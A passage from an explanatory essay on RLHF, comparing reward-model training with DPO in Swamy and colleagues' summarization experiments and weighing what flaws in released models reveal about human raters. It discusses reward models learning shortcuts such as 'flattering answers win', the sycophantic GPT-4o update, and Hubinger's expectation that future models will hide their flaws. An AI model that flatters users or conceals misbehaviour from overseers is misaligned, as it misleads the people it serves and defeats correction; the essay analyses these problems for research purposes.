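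The result is puzzling because a reward model can lose information from the labels but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same solution if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, the two networks usually share almost the same architecture, so the first assumption is roughly plausible.

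They then compared the methods on a summarization task, using Pythia, a family of open language models. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human preference data and the same DPO loss. For the reward-model route, they sampled 25 summaries of each text, ranked them with the reward model, and trained the policy to prefer the top summary to the bottom one. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the share of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones:

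| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human labels | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Reward model, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward model, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Extra training time doesn't explain the difference, since a second pass of DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2%. The researchers also tested whether the reward-model route benefits simply from having more samples, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the results.

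They argue that judging a summary takes a simpler function than writing one, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the limited labels are enough to learn a simple scoring rule. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches all policies, including those that correspond to very complicated rules. As evidence, reward models much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better.

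If the explanation is right, the benefit of the reward-model step should disappear when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which makes writing simpler, and the reward-model step raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In a second test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written reference. The reward model couldn't see the reference, so scoring accurately would have required its exact text, and with that text, writing the best summary would only mean copying it. The reward-model step lowered the ROUGE-L score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of DPO raised it to 0.358.

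Both predictions held, which is good evidence for the hypothesis on this task. The main experiments cover only summarization with small, older models, and GPT-4o judged most of the results. For two-word summaries, GPT-4o also wrote the pairs, ranked them and supplied the references. Two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones in other ways, so ease of judging may not be the only reason the benefit shrank. The hypothesis also predicts that DPO would catch up given unlimited labels, but the gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes tested. The researchers describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

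This explanation depends on how complex judging is compared with writing, not on raters being more capable than the model. It therefore supports the second idea behind the evaluator-advantage account but not the first.

It also doesn't show that the simple rule a reward model learns will be right. A preference for simplicity can even favour a shortcut such as "flattering answers win", because a compliment is easier to recognize than a correct boiling time. Swamy and colleagues themselves note that neither policies nor reward models seem to generalize very well to unfamiliar data.

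A flaw's simplicity helps most once a developer has identified the flaw and collected pairs that isolate it. Even then, it doesn't guarantee a fix, since Bharadwaj and colleagues' targeted pairs worked for jargon but not for sycophancy. The learnability argument therefore supports iterating on the reward model more than expecting to get it right on the first attempt.

### What flaws in released models are evidence for

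Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, described what he had expected of it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought the simplest plausible approach to alignment was to have people rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train the model to take highly rated actions. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to evaluate and because a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he writes that almost all the arguments for failure apply only to models above human level, and that nobody knows how far above.

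Christiano credits RLHF with fixing basic problems that are everywhere in pretrained models. He says it can produce models that don't do things that look bad, although some bad things look fine. Flattery by a chatbot looks bad, so it is the kind of failure he expected RLHF to help with. He also thinks other methods, including imitation, could fix most of the same problems. A chatbot's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its raters' advantage was responsible.

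One research area he recommends is close to the problem of missing eulogies. He wants more work on cases where developers can't train on examples from real use, or where they care about failure rates that are small compared with the size of the fine-tuning dataset. People may be able to judge every such failure correctly and still see too few to train on.

When a visible flaw reaches the public, users usually recognize it quickly, and their complaints are evidence that people judge well. The flaw is much stronger evidence against the claim that good raters are enough than against the claim that raters judge well. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw has a 20% chance of surviving to release if raters judge well and a 30% chance if they judge badly. Someone who was 90% sure that raters judge well should still be 86% sure after seeing it survive. But if good raters were enough, the chance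 of survival would be close to zero, say 1%. Someone who initially gave equal odds to this claim and to the view that raters judge well but other stages can fail should now give the claim only about a 5% chance.

The flaws in released models are also a biased sample. If training on raters' labels removes 95 out of 100 visible flaws, the public sees only the other five, and judging by those alone would make human feedback look useless. Estimating how often raters succeed would require a record of the flaws that appeared in early versions of a model and disappeared after training on the labels.

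Visible flaws give little information about how many hidden flaws there are, because nobody can list the failures that nobody detected. Optimists can still reasonably point out that the known failures were detectable. Hubinger says the misaligned behaviour developers have met so far is the easy kind, since models often write out their bad reasoning and misbehave openly in fictional test scenarios. If alignment requires only training away problems like these, he expects developers to succeed, and he says failing would be "particularly embarrassing". But he expects future models to be better at hiding their flaws.

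Pessimists can point out that these failures happened even though they were detectable. If companies release models with faults that any user can spot, they may do no better with subtle ones. The strength of this argument depends on why the fault got through. A company might knowingly tolerate a few goblins because they do little harm, but still delay a model that gave dangerous advice. The flattering GPT-4o update is stronger evidence for the pessimists, because the flaw was more harmful and OpenAI launched the update even though some of its testers had doubts.
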